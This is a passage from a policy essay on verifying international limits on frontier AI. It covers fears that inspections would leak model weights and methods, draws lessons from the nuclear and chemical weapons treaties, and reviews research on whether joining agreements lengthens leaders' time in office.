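A leak could do more damage with AI than with most weapons. A foreign officer who inspects a missile cannot take it home, and the officer's government would still have to build a factory to copy it. A rival that stole an AI model's weights could run the model almost at once on its own chips.

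A cap on computing could make some secrets even more valuable, because if neither country may use more chips, the one with better training methods will pull ahead. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) therefore argues that a lasting halt to AI development would have to restrict research as well as chips. But research is much harder to see from outside. The paper cites an estimate that about half the new techniques behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips to develop. No known method could reliably find every cluster that small. Inspectors would have to read code, review research plans and question scientists, which would bring them close to the secrets that companies most want to protect. An agreement that also restricted research would therefore make accusations of leaking more plausible.

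### Confirming compliance while revealing less

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 try to let inspectors get an answer without seeing the information behind it. In the invented example, this would reduce what A learns at each level of p.

The least intrusive proposals do not involve inspecting AI models. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) is about recognising individual chips to confirm where they are. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) presents software that tries to spot secret training runs from readings produced by a running computer system. Either method could help enforce a simple limit, but would not show whether a permitted model had passed its safety tests.

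A second approach is to record everything and inspect very little of it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that captures the data entering and leaving a cluster of chips, so that both sides can trust a later check. For example, the developer might declare what it ran and keep the records. Inspectors would pick a few stretches of the work at random, and a small set of computers that both sides have secured would rerun them. If the results matched the recorded traffic, the inspectors would learn that the declaration was accurate, and the weights would never leave the secured computers. The method cannot find undeclared chips.

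A third approach is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the data that make it true. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), existing systems can prove that a particular model produced a given output, that a developer carried out each step of training as declared, or that training had a certain property. One such proof shows that a model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor, and the computation it requires doesn't grow with the length of training. Proving each training step takes far more computation, and fine-tuning is the natural place to start because it changes only a small part of the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports an earlier judgement that these proofs are too inefficient for verifying large training runs, and that a neutral, jointly trusted cluster would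 be more practical.

AI systems could also act as inspectors. Scher suggests having one read a company's code and report only whether the code breaks the rules. The two governments would need to be sure that the system was competent, that nobody could trick it, and that it had seen all the code.

These schemes all replace trust in people with trust in equipment. The inspected country must believe that a device isn't secretly copying its models, and the inspecting country must believe that nobody has tampered with the device. Baker and colleagues found plausible ways to address each difficulty they identified, but warned that states could probably evade the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin much sooner, but interviews may also leak the most, because a nervous engineer can easily say more than the question requires.

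### Why the accusation is hard to answer

A leak happens when a rival learns something useful that it did not already know, and a perceived leak happens when people at home believe this has happened or soon will. Either can occur without the other. A spy on an inspection team might copy a training method without anyone ever finding out, and the leader would suffer no political harm. A leader could also lose support over inspections that leaked nothing.

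The accusation can arise without an agreement. No inspector had entered an American AI data centre under a deal with China when President Trump said in September 2026 that joint action could hand over secrets, according to 观察者网's *特朗普泼脏水* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site.

Voters have almost no way to check whether an inspection leaked important secrets. Governments classify the details of military AI, and companies keep their training methods confidential. A leader who wants to prove that nothing important got out would have to describe what the inspectors saw and what the country kept from them, which would help the rival work out where the important secrets are. The leader can only ask voters for their trust, and that appeal is least persuasive when the leader is seen as a dove.

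Companies own many of the secrets that inspections could expose. If a leading developer announced that inspectors had exposed its methods, few outsiders could contradict it. The claim might be true, or the developer might be making it only because it dislikes the agreement. Officials could ask for evidence, but the company could refuse to publish it on the grounds that this would also reveal its secrets.

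Better technology may not do much to ease fears of leaked secrets. A zero-knowledge proof could satisfy a cryptographer that a model's weights are safe, but most voters would still have to take the cryptographer's word for it. An endorsement from hawkish senators with access to classified briefings would probably reassure more people. A leader could also point to the precedent of nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, which have rules on what inspectors may see.

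Opponents, perhaps including the same senators who warn about leaked secrets, can also criticize an agreement for weak verification. This was among the most damaging criticisms of the nuclear ban treaty in the American survey. If a leader responds with stricter inspections, the accusation about secrets becomes more believable, but loosening inspections to protect secrets invites the criticism about cheating.

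Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic politics obstructs arms control only because hawks in each country demand inspections that the other country cannot safely accept. This is too strong, because partisanship can also block a treaty, as it helped to do with the test ban. But if these demands are even part of the obstacle, inspections that revealed less would probably remove an honest objection and leave the remaining opponents with a weaker case.

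### Secrets that leak without an agreement

Supporters of an agreement can reply that AI secrets leak even without inspections. The clearest recent example is the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted of stealing the company's AI trade secrets. In August 2026 a federal judge in California upheld the theft conviction but acquitted Ding of espionage. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence of intentional collusion with the Chinese government. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

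If a feeble effort could get confidential material out of Google, a capable intelligence service could presumably get more. But this single case doesn't show how much material leaks overall or whether what was stolen helped anyone.

Knowledge also spreads legally. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model and a paper on how it was trained, so rivals everywhere could study it. Later that year Meta hired several researchers from OpenAI. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier AI. Any of them who changes jobs takes some knowledge along, regardless of their contract. But the Meta hires moved knowledge between American companies, and a hawk would care much more about knowledge reaching China.

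The reply is stronger for some secrets than for others. Suppose, with invented figures, that a training method has a 30% chance of reaching a rival within a year, and that inspections add a separate 10% chance. The total risk rises by about a quarter, to 37%. If well-guarded model weights start with a 2% chance of leaking, the same inspections make the risk nearly six times as high, at almost 12%. Supporters can fairly say that inspections add little to the danger for methods that thousands of people already know, but not for weights, so an agreement would be easier to defend if inspectors never had access to weights.

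If secrets leak through an inspector, people can blame the leader who agreed to the inspection, whereas they can blame an employee's theft on the employee, the company's security or the foreign buyer. Opponents of inspection can cite the Ding case too, as proof that Chinese firms want American AI secrets badly enough to benefit from theft, and so as a reason to keep inspectors out.

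## How nuclear and chemical treaties dealt with fears of espionage

When the US government proposed in 1945 and 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, American senators accused it of giving away atomic secrets. West German and Japanese critics later made similar complaints about the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, as did American critics about the Chemical Weapons Convention. The 1946 plans failed, but the two later treaties survived, partly because governments wrote inspection rules that the affected industries could accept.

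### The atomic secret in 1946

After Hiroshima, many Americans thought that the US monopoly on the bomb rested on a secret. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that about 70% of people polled in September 1945 did not want to share the secret, although 90% thought the United States couldn't keep it for long. Scientists replied that there was no scientific secret to guard. Other countries mostly lacked the factories and practical experience.

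Even before any spy scandal, senators objected that international talks could give away atomic secrets. In December 1945 Secretary of State James Byrnes agreed in Moscow that a United Nations commission should work on atomic energy in four stages, starting with the exchange of basic scientific information and ending with inspection. Senators had warned Byrnes that this order would release too much before there were any safeguards. Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican, went to the White House to protest. TIME's *International Safety in a Package* reported that he left with President Harry Truman's promise to release no atomic secrets until a full security system was in effect. Truman also complained about Byrnes, writing in a memorandum now in the Truman Library that he had been "completely in the dark" about the conference.

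The government's experts tried to answer the senators in the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report after the two officials who oversaw it. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous atomic plant. The United States would eventually have to hand over its knowledge and factories, but only in stages.

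*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, treats knowledge and factories separately in its chapter on the transition to international control. Theoretical knowledge might save a rival a year or so, or no time at all, and the rival would still need many years to produce a weapon. The first disclosures would include "almost nothing of know-how". American bombs and plants would stay where they were, so the United States would still be ahead if the plan collapsed halfway.

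In February 1946, a month before the report came out, newspapers revealed that a Soviet spy ring had been operating in Canada. Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had exposed it the previous autumn, and the American, British and Canadian leaders had known for months. *Liminal 1946* (Wellerstein, 2013) says that General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, leaked the story. Zaidi and Dafoe are less sure and mention the FBI and the Justice Department as other possible sources. Wellerstein says Groves was not very worried about the ring itself because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he considered important. But the story was useful to people who wanted more secrecy.

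Congress was then considering a bill by Senator Brien McMahon to put atomic energy under civilian control. The original version allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. Groves opposed the bill, partly because he thought its security provisions were weak (Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*). Senators already agreed that the country should keep its atomic secret, and argued mainly about whether civilians or soldiers should guard it, according to TIME's *All Over Again*.

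The scandal also cast suspicion on the scientists who were campaigning for international control, the people best qualified to judge whether a plan was technically safe. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist convicted of spying, said he had acted out of social responsibility. Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, notes that this defense sounded much like what law-abiding scientists were writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

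McMahon and his colleagues gave way and renamed the bill's section on "Dissemination of Information" as "Control of Information". They also created a legal category called "restricted data", which covered both civilian and military knowledge. The final law's penalties for betraying it included death. The law also barred exchanges with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed (Wu, 1972, *The Baruch Plan*).

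The law made no exception for Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. In January 1947 British ministers secretly decided that Britain would make its own. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, told them, "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it." Britain might have gone ahead anyway, since it had started planning plutonium production in September 1945. The two countries later resumed a limited exchange, but it broke down in 1950 after the exposure of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British programme who had spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos. Congress relaxed the rules slightly in 1951, but full cooperation returned only with an agreement in 1958.

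### Did the spy scandal defeat international control?

The spy scandal clearly influenced the McMahon Act, but its role in the failure of the international negotiations is less clear. After the scandal broke, the American government still published the Acheson–Lilienthal report, and in June 1946 its negotiator, Bernard Baruch, presented a tougher version of the plan at the United Nations. The McMahon Act also left room for an agreement because, as Wu points out, any international arrangement that Congress or the Senate approved would override conflicting parts of the law.

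The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed on almost every important point. Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet uranium first and swift punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them. The United States would give up its bombs only as the last step. The Soviet plan, which Andrei Gromyko presented five days later, would have required countries to destroy all atomic weapons within three months of its taking effect. It kept the veto and left each country to punish its own violators. In private, a Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside" (OSTI's *International Control*). The commission endorsed the American position in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because Moscow had a veto in the Security Council (Wilson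 Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*).

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than one sufficient cause. The historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko give the spy scandal more weight. According to a Times Higher Education review of their book, *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, they argue that publicity about espionage had made it "political suicide" for Truman to trust Moscow and give up the atomic monopoly. These views are compatible, since the scandal probably reduced what Truman could offer, but Stalin's government would probably have rejected outside inspection even under a more generous plan.

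Because Truman made concessions on secrecy, it is hard to know how much defying the senators would have hurt him politically. His party lost Congress in November 1946, but voters had other complaints, such as rising prices and shortages, and he won the presidential election two years later. Some officials thought that negotiating would itself be popular, and that they could blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed. A leader takes little domestic risk by making a proposal that the other side will probably refuse.

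Secrecy also distorted the debate. Groves convinced Truman that the American monopoly would last a long time, and few people challenged him because they assumed he knew more than they did. Scientists who expected the Soviet Union to catch up within a few years were closer to the truth. The Soviet Union already had some of the secrets that the McMahon Act kept from Britain, and it tested a bomb in August 1949 with the help of information from Fuchs.

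### Commercial secrets and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they were not diverting nuclear material from civilian use. The treaty did not require these checks, called safeguards, in the five countries that already had nuclear weapons.

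West Germany and Japan were building nuclear industries to compete with American ones. Inspectors would see the inside of a West German fuel factory but not its American competitor, and some of them might come from competing or hostile countries. According to an IAEA account, countries without nuclear weapons feared industrial espionage. They insisted that the nuclear powers open their civilian plants to inspection too.

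In West Germany, industry's worries gave conservatives another reason to dislike a treaty they already opposed. Conservatives feared that signing would leave the country "defenseless" against Moscow, according to the National Security Archive, an American research institute that publishes declassified documents. Konrad Adenauer, a former chancellor, compared the treaty to the Morgenthau Plan, an American wartime proposal to strip Germany of its heavy industry. It is therefore hard to say how much of the opposition came from a fear of spying.

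Kurt Kiesinger, the conservative chancellor until 1969, never approved the treaty. His government had spent a year and a half trying to change its terms before it opened for signature (Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*). But staying out also had risks. A secret government note from September 1968 described it as fairly likely that the treaty would take effect and that West Germany's four non-nuclear partners in Euratom, the European atomic energy community, would join (Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Consequences of a German non-signing of the NP Treaty*, 1968).

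Willy Brandt's new centre-left government signed the NPT in November 1969 but postponed ratification. Euratom already inspected its members' nuclear plants, and Bonn wanted it to keep that role. IALANA's *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020), published by a lawyers' group that opposes nuclear weapons, reproduces the government's conditions. The new inspections had to leave the rights and duties of Euratom and its members unchanged, and the European Commission had to negotiate the details with the IAEA. A US Embassy Bonn telegram (1969) reported that West German ratification would depend on those talks. Brandt used a domestic constraint as a bargaining advantage, much as Putnam's theory would predict.

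### Counting material without studying the factory

In 1971, the IAEA's members agreed on a model safeguards agreement that required the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets and request only the information it needed. If a government considered a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors could study the drawings on the government's premises instead of taking copies away. Governments could also refuse individual inspectors.

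The model agreement normally limited routine inspections to "strategic points", places where inspectors could measure the nuclear material passing through a plant. Suppose a factory starts the month with 400 kilograms of enriched uranium, receives 250 and ships out 230. It should have 420 left. If inspectors find 418 and their measurements are accurate to within 3 kilograms, they have no evidence that any was taken. They learn how much uranium the factory handles, but not how it makes fuel.

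The rules that reassured industry also made inspections less effective against a state determined to cheat, because inspectors who only count declared material at agreed points may miss a secret plant somewhere else. Iraq later ran an undeclared weapons programme while under safeguards, and after the programme was discovered in 1991, the IAEA sought broader powers.

The IAEA and Euratom signed an agreement in April 1973. Euratom would continue its inspections, and the IAEA would check its findings and take part in some of its visits. *West Germany's Diplomatic Actions* (Tsuzaki, 2014) describes this agreement as an essential condition for West German ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The government could then present the treaty to parliament as a modest administrative change. Its bill (Deutscher Bundestag, *Drucksache 7/994*) said the inspections would cost the federal government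 money only if its contributions to the IAEA and Euratom went up. Parliament approved the treaty in 1974, and West Germany completed ratification in May 1975.

Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in February 1970 and ratified it in June 1976. It had no equivalent of Euratom, and its government did not want Japanese companies to face stricter inspections than their European competitors. It negotiated for comparable treatment, with Japan's national inspectorate doing much of the accounting for nuclear material and the IAEA verifying the results. As in West Germany, fear of espionage was only one reason for opposition. Some members of the governing party wanted to keep open the option of building nuclear weapons, and others doubted that American protection would last.

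The United States and Britain made a concession too. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to accept IAEA safeguards at American civilian nuclear plants, and Britain made a similar offer. The treaty did not require this, and inspecting civilian plants could not show whether either country was building more bombs. The offers were mainly meant to answer the complaint that only countries without nuclear weapons would have to expose their industries.

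Neither West Germany's nor Japan's leader lost office because of the treaty. Brandt resigned in May 1974 over an East German spy on his staff, and his successor, Helmut Schmidt, finished the ratification. Takeo Miki, Japan's prime minister in 1976, resigned that December after a poor election result and a fight within his party over the Lockheed bribery scandal. Signing the treaty, negotiating the inspections and ratifying the result took long enough to spread the political risk over several governments, so no single leader had to do all three.

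*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests that countries accepted such intrusive inspections because they strongly believed in the danger of nuclear war. That belief surely helped, but West Germany and Japan were still concerned about commercial secrets and held out for years until they got better terms.

### Chemical companies and the 1997 Senate vote

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, posed a larger problem for private business. Many ordinary chemicals can also be used to make weapons, so inspectors have to visit commercial plants, where they might learn about a company's catalysts, production methods or customers. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out routine inspections and challenge inspections, which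 follow an accusation by another member.

In the United States, the best-known opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention were politicians and former defence officials, not chemical companies. Senator Jesse Helms led the opposition, and the former defence secretaries Caspar Weinberger, Donald Rumsfeld and James Schlesinger testified against the treaty. Critics argued that it would give foreign inspectors an excellent opportunity for industrial spying, that it was impossible to verify, and that the most dangerous countries would not join or would cheat.

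The large chemical manufacturers disagreed, and senators could not easily dismiss their view because the companies knew what secrets they had to protect. Industry representatives had advised governments during the negotiations in Geneva, and companies had hosted trial inspections to find out what visitors would see. The manufacturers also had commercial reasons to want the treaty, which restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out. If the Senate rejected it, American exporters would lose sales. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade group, estimated the possible loss at up to $600 million a year.

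The confidentiality annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the OPCW to classify sensitive information, give it only to staff who need it and have them sign secrecy agreements. The director-general can discipline employees who break these rules, and can lift their legal immunity in serious cases. But the organisation is not liable for a leak by its staff, so a company whose formula reached a competitor might get little compensation.

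During a challenge inspection, the host can use managed access, a set of rules for protecting sensitive information while showing that the site complies. It can remove confidential papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether a listed substance is present. It can let inspectors choose a sample of buildings at random instead of visiting them all. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way.

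These rules suited defence officials as well as companies. In 1984 the United States had proposed letting inspectors go almost anywhere at short notice. By 1991 it had backed away from that proposal, after considering more carefully what inspectors might see at American military sites. The convention's protections have been tested little, because no government requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years.

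President Bill Clinton still needed 67 votes in the Senate for the Chemical Weapons Convention. His administration had put off a vote in September 1996 after Bob Dole, his Republican opponent in that year's presidential election, came out against the treaty. Dole endorsed it in April 1997, and the Republican leader, Trent Lott, supported it after Clinton promised to withdraw if other countries misused its provisions on sharing technology. The Senate approved it 74 to 26, five days before it took effect.

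The approval came with 28 conditions, and several dealt directly with leaks and searches:

| Worry | What the Senate required |
|---|---|
| Foreign laboratories could analyse American samples | No sample collected in the United States may go abroad for analysis |
| An OPCW employee could disclose business secrets | The United States must withhold half its contribution if the OPCW will not lift the immunity of an employee who deliberately caused a loss |
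| Inspectors could search private property without consent | Officials must first get a warrant, with a stricter standard for challenge inspections |

Senators removed five tougher conditions, including one that would have barred inspectors from certain countries and one that would have delayed American membership until Russia and others joined. The remaining conditions let wavering Republicans say they had protected American business. But those conditions also weakened the inspections somewhat, since other countries could ask for similar exceptions.

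Clinton did not suffer politically for ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, though he had already won his second term and could not run again. The chemical industry had lobbied for that treaty, but the nuclear test ban, which the Senate rejected two years later, had no comparable industry behind it.

Arms control treaties could not take industry support for granted. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and in 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add verification. Wasil and colleagues attribute the rejection to concern about proprietary information. Drug and biotechnology companies were much less comfortable with inspections than chemical companies had been. One likely reason is that a thief can grow a small stolen sample of a microbe into as much as they need.

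### How far the precedents apply to AI

Inspectors could measure computing power somewhat as the IAEA measures uranium, working only at agreed points in a data centre. An inspectorate that companies already trusted could do some of this work, as Euratom did in Europe. But the United States and China have no such shared body, so they would have to create one or accept inspectors they both considered neutral.

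Managed access is harder to apply to AI. A chemical company can log off its computers before inspectors arrive without hiding the chemicals in its tanks, but inspectors at a data centre would need to check the computers themselves. AI inspections would therefore depend more heavily on methods that give a yes-or-no answer without showing the underlying code, much as a chemical test can be limited to listed substances.

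The fear of leaks is also more reasonable for AI than it was for nuclear or chemical weapons. The Acheson–Lilienthal report could reassure Americans by distinguishing knowledge of how to build a bomb from the factories needed to build one, but that argument fails for model weights, which a thief could use almost at once. Penalties such as the Senate's cut to OPCW funding might deter a careless employee but could not recover a copied model, so in this respect AI may resemble biology more than chemistry.

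Winning industry support for an AI agreement would also be different. Zaidi and Dafoe note that governments controlled early nuclear technology, whereas private companies are developing most AI. The chemical industry had many companies and a trade association that could speak for them. Only a few companies lead in AI, so an objection from any one of them would matter more. But all of them could help draft the rules and test those rules in trial inspections before a leader asked legislators to vote.

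Companies would still need a reason to want an agreement. Chemical manufacturers had one because, under the Chemical Weapons Convention's trade restrictions, they would have lost customers if their countries had stayed outside it. An AI agreement could give members easier access to chips or markets. This incentive would be weaker in the United States and China, whose companies have large markets at home and whose governments would be setting the terms.

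Time may be the greatest difficulty. West Germany ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty nearly seven years after it opened for signature, and negotiators spent more than a decade on the chemical convention. AI companies would release many generations of models in that time. Governments that want an agreement sooner would have to work out the inspection and confidentiality rules with companies before the diplomats finish. They would also be wise to do so before the next spy scandal, because the 1946 scandal broke before anyone had agreed on what inspectors would be allowed to see.

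## Do agreements lengthen or shorten a leader's time in office?

Leaders who join international agreements tend to stay in office longer than leaders who don't. Researchers have found this pattern for international organisations, trade agreements, investment treaties and human rights treaties. Joining may not be the reason, because leaders who were already secure may join more often. None of these studies measures the effect of joining an AI agreement.

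### A leader's yearly risk

The broadest evidence comes from a 2025 study in *Foreign Policy Analysis* that covered 165 countries from 1975 to 2014. It tested whether leaders were less likely to lose office when their countries belonged to more intergovernmental organisations, meaning bodies with at least three member states and some permanent structure, such as a headquarters or staff. France had the most memberships in the data, with 125 in 1999.

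The study counted a leader as having failed if soldiers or rebels removed them, they lost an election, they left under severe political pressure, or a challenger replaced them. Read literally, the last category is broad enough to include a president who reaches a term limit and hands over to the opposition, even though voters never had the chance to reject that president.

The study used a logit model, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of an event. The model used "fixed effects" to compare each country with itself at other times, so lasting differences between countries, such as Sweden and Chad, could not produce the result. It also controlled for the leader's age and years in office, and a fuller version added income, growth, foreign aid, oil, democracy and domestic unrest.

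Each additional membership had a coefficient of −0.043, which multiplies the odds by 0.958. For an organisation that holds leaders' summits, such as NATO or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the coefficient was −0.279, which multiplies the odds by 0.757. Each multiplier is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the coefficient.

Suppose a leader has a 10% chance of losing office in a given year. The odds are one to nine, or 0.111. An additional membership reduces them to 0.106, which is a probability of about 9.6%. An additional organisation with summits reduces them to 0.084, or about 7.8%. The same multipliers make a smaller absolute difference to a leader who is already safe:

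| Yearly risk before joining | After joining one more organisation | After joining one more with summits |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 9.6% | 7.8% |
| 30% | 29.1% | 24.5% |

According to the study, an additional membership lowers a leader's odds of losing office by 4.3%. The study loosely describes this as making the leader "4.3 percent more likely to stay in power". For a leader with a 10% risk of losing office, the chance of staying rises only from 90% to 90.4%.

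Small differences in yearly risk add up over time. A leader with a steady 10% yearly risk of losing office has a 43% chance of lasting eight years. Membership in one more ordinary organisation would raise this to about 45%, and membership in one more organisation with summits would raise it to 52%.

The summit estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for yearly risk of about 6.5% to 9.2%. In a model that included organisations both with and without summits, the summit coefficient shrank to −0.215 and was significant only at the looser 10% level. The effect of total memberships was no longer significant in a model that used their logarithm, which gives less weight to each new membership for countries that already have many.

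The study suggests that membership could help a leader stay in office mainly by bringing economic or security benefits and by reassuring citizens about the leader if they trust the organisation more than their own government. Summits also give leaders television coverage, meetings with powerful counterparts and sometimes a trade deal. They can make a repressive leader look respectable too. Cambodia's Hun Sen blocked opposition politicians from returning shortly before an ASEAN summit in 2019.

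### Voters, investors and the inner circle

Different agreements seem to help different kinds of leader. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2012), in *Leadership Survival, Regime Type, Policy Uncertainty and PTA Accession*, studied preferential trade agreements, in which countries lower trade barriers for one another. These agreements limit how far a government can change its trade policy, so people can plan with more confidence and the economy wastes less. Leaders who signed stayed in office longer, and the benefit was greater in democracies.

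Mansfield and Milner (2017), in *The Domestic Politics of Preferential Trade Agreements in Hard Times*, suggest another reason why voters might reward a leader for signing an agreement. In a downturn, voters can't easily tell whether the government was just unlucky or harmed the economy by protecting favoured industries. A leader who has signed a trade agreement can point out that it limited such favours.

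The test covers democracies from 1960 to 2011 and uses a Cox model, a standard tool for studying how long something lasts. The model estimates the hazard, which is the chance of losing office at a given time among leaders still in office until then. A coefficient converts much as it does in the logit model, but the converted value multiplies the hazard instead of the odds.

When the economy was not growing, signers had a 39% lower hazard of losing office under a strict definition of democracy (coefficient −0.495) and a 27% lower hazard under a looser one (−0.310). In a separate model for recessions, also using the looser definition, signers had a hazard 21% lower than non-signers in ordinary years and 63% lower in recessions. The extra reduction in recessions was only marginally significant, and under the strict definition it could easily have been due to chance.

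Investment treaties seem to help autocrats more. Arias, Hollyer and Rosendorff, in *Cooperative Autocracies*, explain this with a model of a foreign company that is deciding whether to invest. The company fears that the government will seize its assets. Under a treaty, it can take the government to an international tribunal. The share of the investment that the company can expect to keep is:

ψ = (1 − α) + α · π · (1 − p)

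Here α is the chance that the government will try to take everything, π is the chance that a court or tribunal will overrule it, and p is the highest tax the government had promised to charge. In an invented example, p is 20%, and a treaty raises π from 20% to 70%:

| | Chance of attempted seizure | Share kept without a treaty | Share kept with a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 60% | 50% | 74% |
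| Democracy | 10% | 92% | 96% |

The treaty is worth six times as much to a company investing in the autocracy as to one investing in the democracy, because the democracy already looked safe. New investment can then help an autocrat stay in power by improving the economy and by enriching the small group whose support the autocrat needs. In Indonesia under Suharto, for example, foreign companies felt they had to do business with the ruler's family.

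Arias and his colleagues followed 1,179 leaders in 143 countries between 1960 and 2013. They estimated that a leader's first investment treaty cut the risk of losing office at any given time by 87% in the most autocratic countries. They could not distinguish the effect from zero in countries that scored 5 or more on a democracy scale from −10 to 10.

The 87% is hard to reconcile with the article's coefficients. The model uses the logarithm of one plus the number of treaties, which rises from 0 to 0.69 with the first treaty. In the most autocratic countries, the coefficient on that logarithm is −0.34 − (10 × 0.04), or −0.74. Multiplying −0.74 by 0.69 gives −0.51, which corresponds to a reduction of about 40%. A version of the model that lets the effect change over time gives about 45% at the start of a leader's tenure.

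Even 40% looks too large to be the effect of one treaty. In the same model, one percentage point of economic growth lowers the hazard of losing office by about 4%, so a first treaty would protect the most autocratic leaders about as much as 13 additional points of growth in a year. Some of the 40% probably reflects differences between leaders who sign treaties and those who don't.

The contrast between autocracies and democracies is also less clear than the article's main result suggests. Its *Supplementary Material* (2018) estimates the two groups separately. With economic and other controls, the coefficient was −0.19 in both, or a hazard about 12% lower after the first treaty, but only the estimate for autocracies was statistically significant. The data therefore don't rule out a similar benefit for democratic leaders.

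Among autocrats, those who ruled without political parties had the most to gain. In one version of the model, a first treaty was associated with a 54% lower hazard of losing office for them, but only a 14% lower hazard for autocrats in states with at least one party. If other agreements followed a similar pattern, the leader of an established one-party state such as China would gain relatively little.

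### Treaties that make losing office more dangerous

Autocrats who ratify human rights treaties last longer in office, even though the treaties bring them little investment. *Do Human Rights Agreements Prolong the Tenure of Autocratic Ratifiers?* (Hollyer and Rosendorff, 2012) compared autocrats who had ratified none of twenty human rights agreements and declarations with those who had ratified half. In their fifth year in office, about 15 in 100 non-ratifiers would lose power, compared with 9 in 100 ratifiers.

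In an earlier article, *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011) examined 129 authoritarian leaders between 1985 and 1996. Leaders who signed the United Nations treaty had about half the hazard of losing office that non-signers had (the coefficients for signing ranged from −0.66 to −0.71). Signers had also tended to torture more beforehand than non-signers.

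Their explanation is almost the opposite of the one for investment treaties. The convention makes it easier for foreign courts to prosecute a former ruler who has used torture, so signing makes a comfortable exile less likely. A ruler who signs and keeps torturing has more to lose from losing power, and will fight harder to keep it. Opponents may see this determination in the signature and give up. Idriss Déby signed for Chad in 1995 while facing armed rebels, and some of them made peace two years later.

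Hollyer and Rosendorff also describe a third possibility, that the toughest autocrats are both the most willing to sign and the hardest to remove. In that case, the treaty itself would do nothing to keep them in power. Hollyer and Rosendorff said their results could not separate this selection effect from the other two explanations.

An AI agreement would probably not help a leader in this way. Breaking one might lead to sanctions against a country or fines for a company, but a leader would not normally expect to go to prison after losing office because of an unauthorised training run. The human rights results are therefore a poor guide to AI agreements, even if the human rights treaties did lengthen tenure.

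### Does joining cause leaders to last longer?

A selection effect can make a useless agreement look very helpful. Suppose 100 secure leaders each have a 5% yearly risk of losing office, and 100 insecure leaders each have a 15% risk. An agreement has no effect on anyone's risk, but secure leaders are more likely to join:

| | Join | Stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Secure leaders | 80 | 20 |
| Insecure leaders | 20 | 80 |
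| Average yearly risk | 7% | 13% |

Leaders who join an agreement appear to be nearly twice as safe in office as those who don't. Even if joining raised every member's risk of losing office by two percentage points, their average risk would be 9%, and the agreement would still look beneficial.

Secure leaders have several reasons to join more agreements. They can risk upsetting some supporters, and they expect to still be in office when the benefits arrive. They also have more time to sign agreements. Hosni Mubarak, who ruled Egypt for almost thirty years, signed 95 investment treaties, more than any other leader in the data compiled by Arias and his colleagues. Mansfield and Milner warned that long-serving leaders might sign more trade agreements for this reason, and that competent leaders might be better at both negotiating and staying in power. They called their results on tenure preliminary.

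Labeling leaders by whether they ever signed a treaty can make signing appear to lengthen time in office, because leaders who lose office early have less chance to sign. If half of a group of leaders lose office in their first year, before a treaty opens for signature, all of them count as non-signers. Hollyer and Rosendorff's simplest analysis of the torture convention labels leaders this way, although they reported similar results from other versions. Mansfield and Milner reduced the problem by counting leaders as signers only from the year they signed.

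Researchers have tried to account for selection by matching similar leaders. The *Supplementary Material* pairs 369 leaders who signed investment treaties with 369 who did not, and still shows a lower risk of losing office for the autocrats who signed. But researchers can match leaders only on what they can measure, such as income or growth, and they can't easily measure whether the army is loyal.

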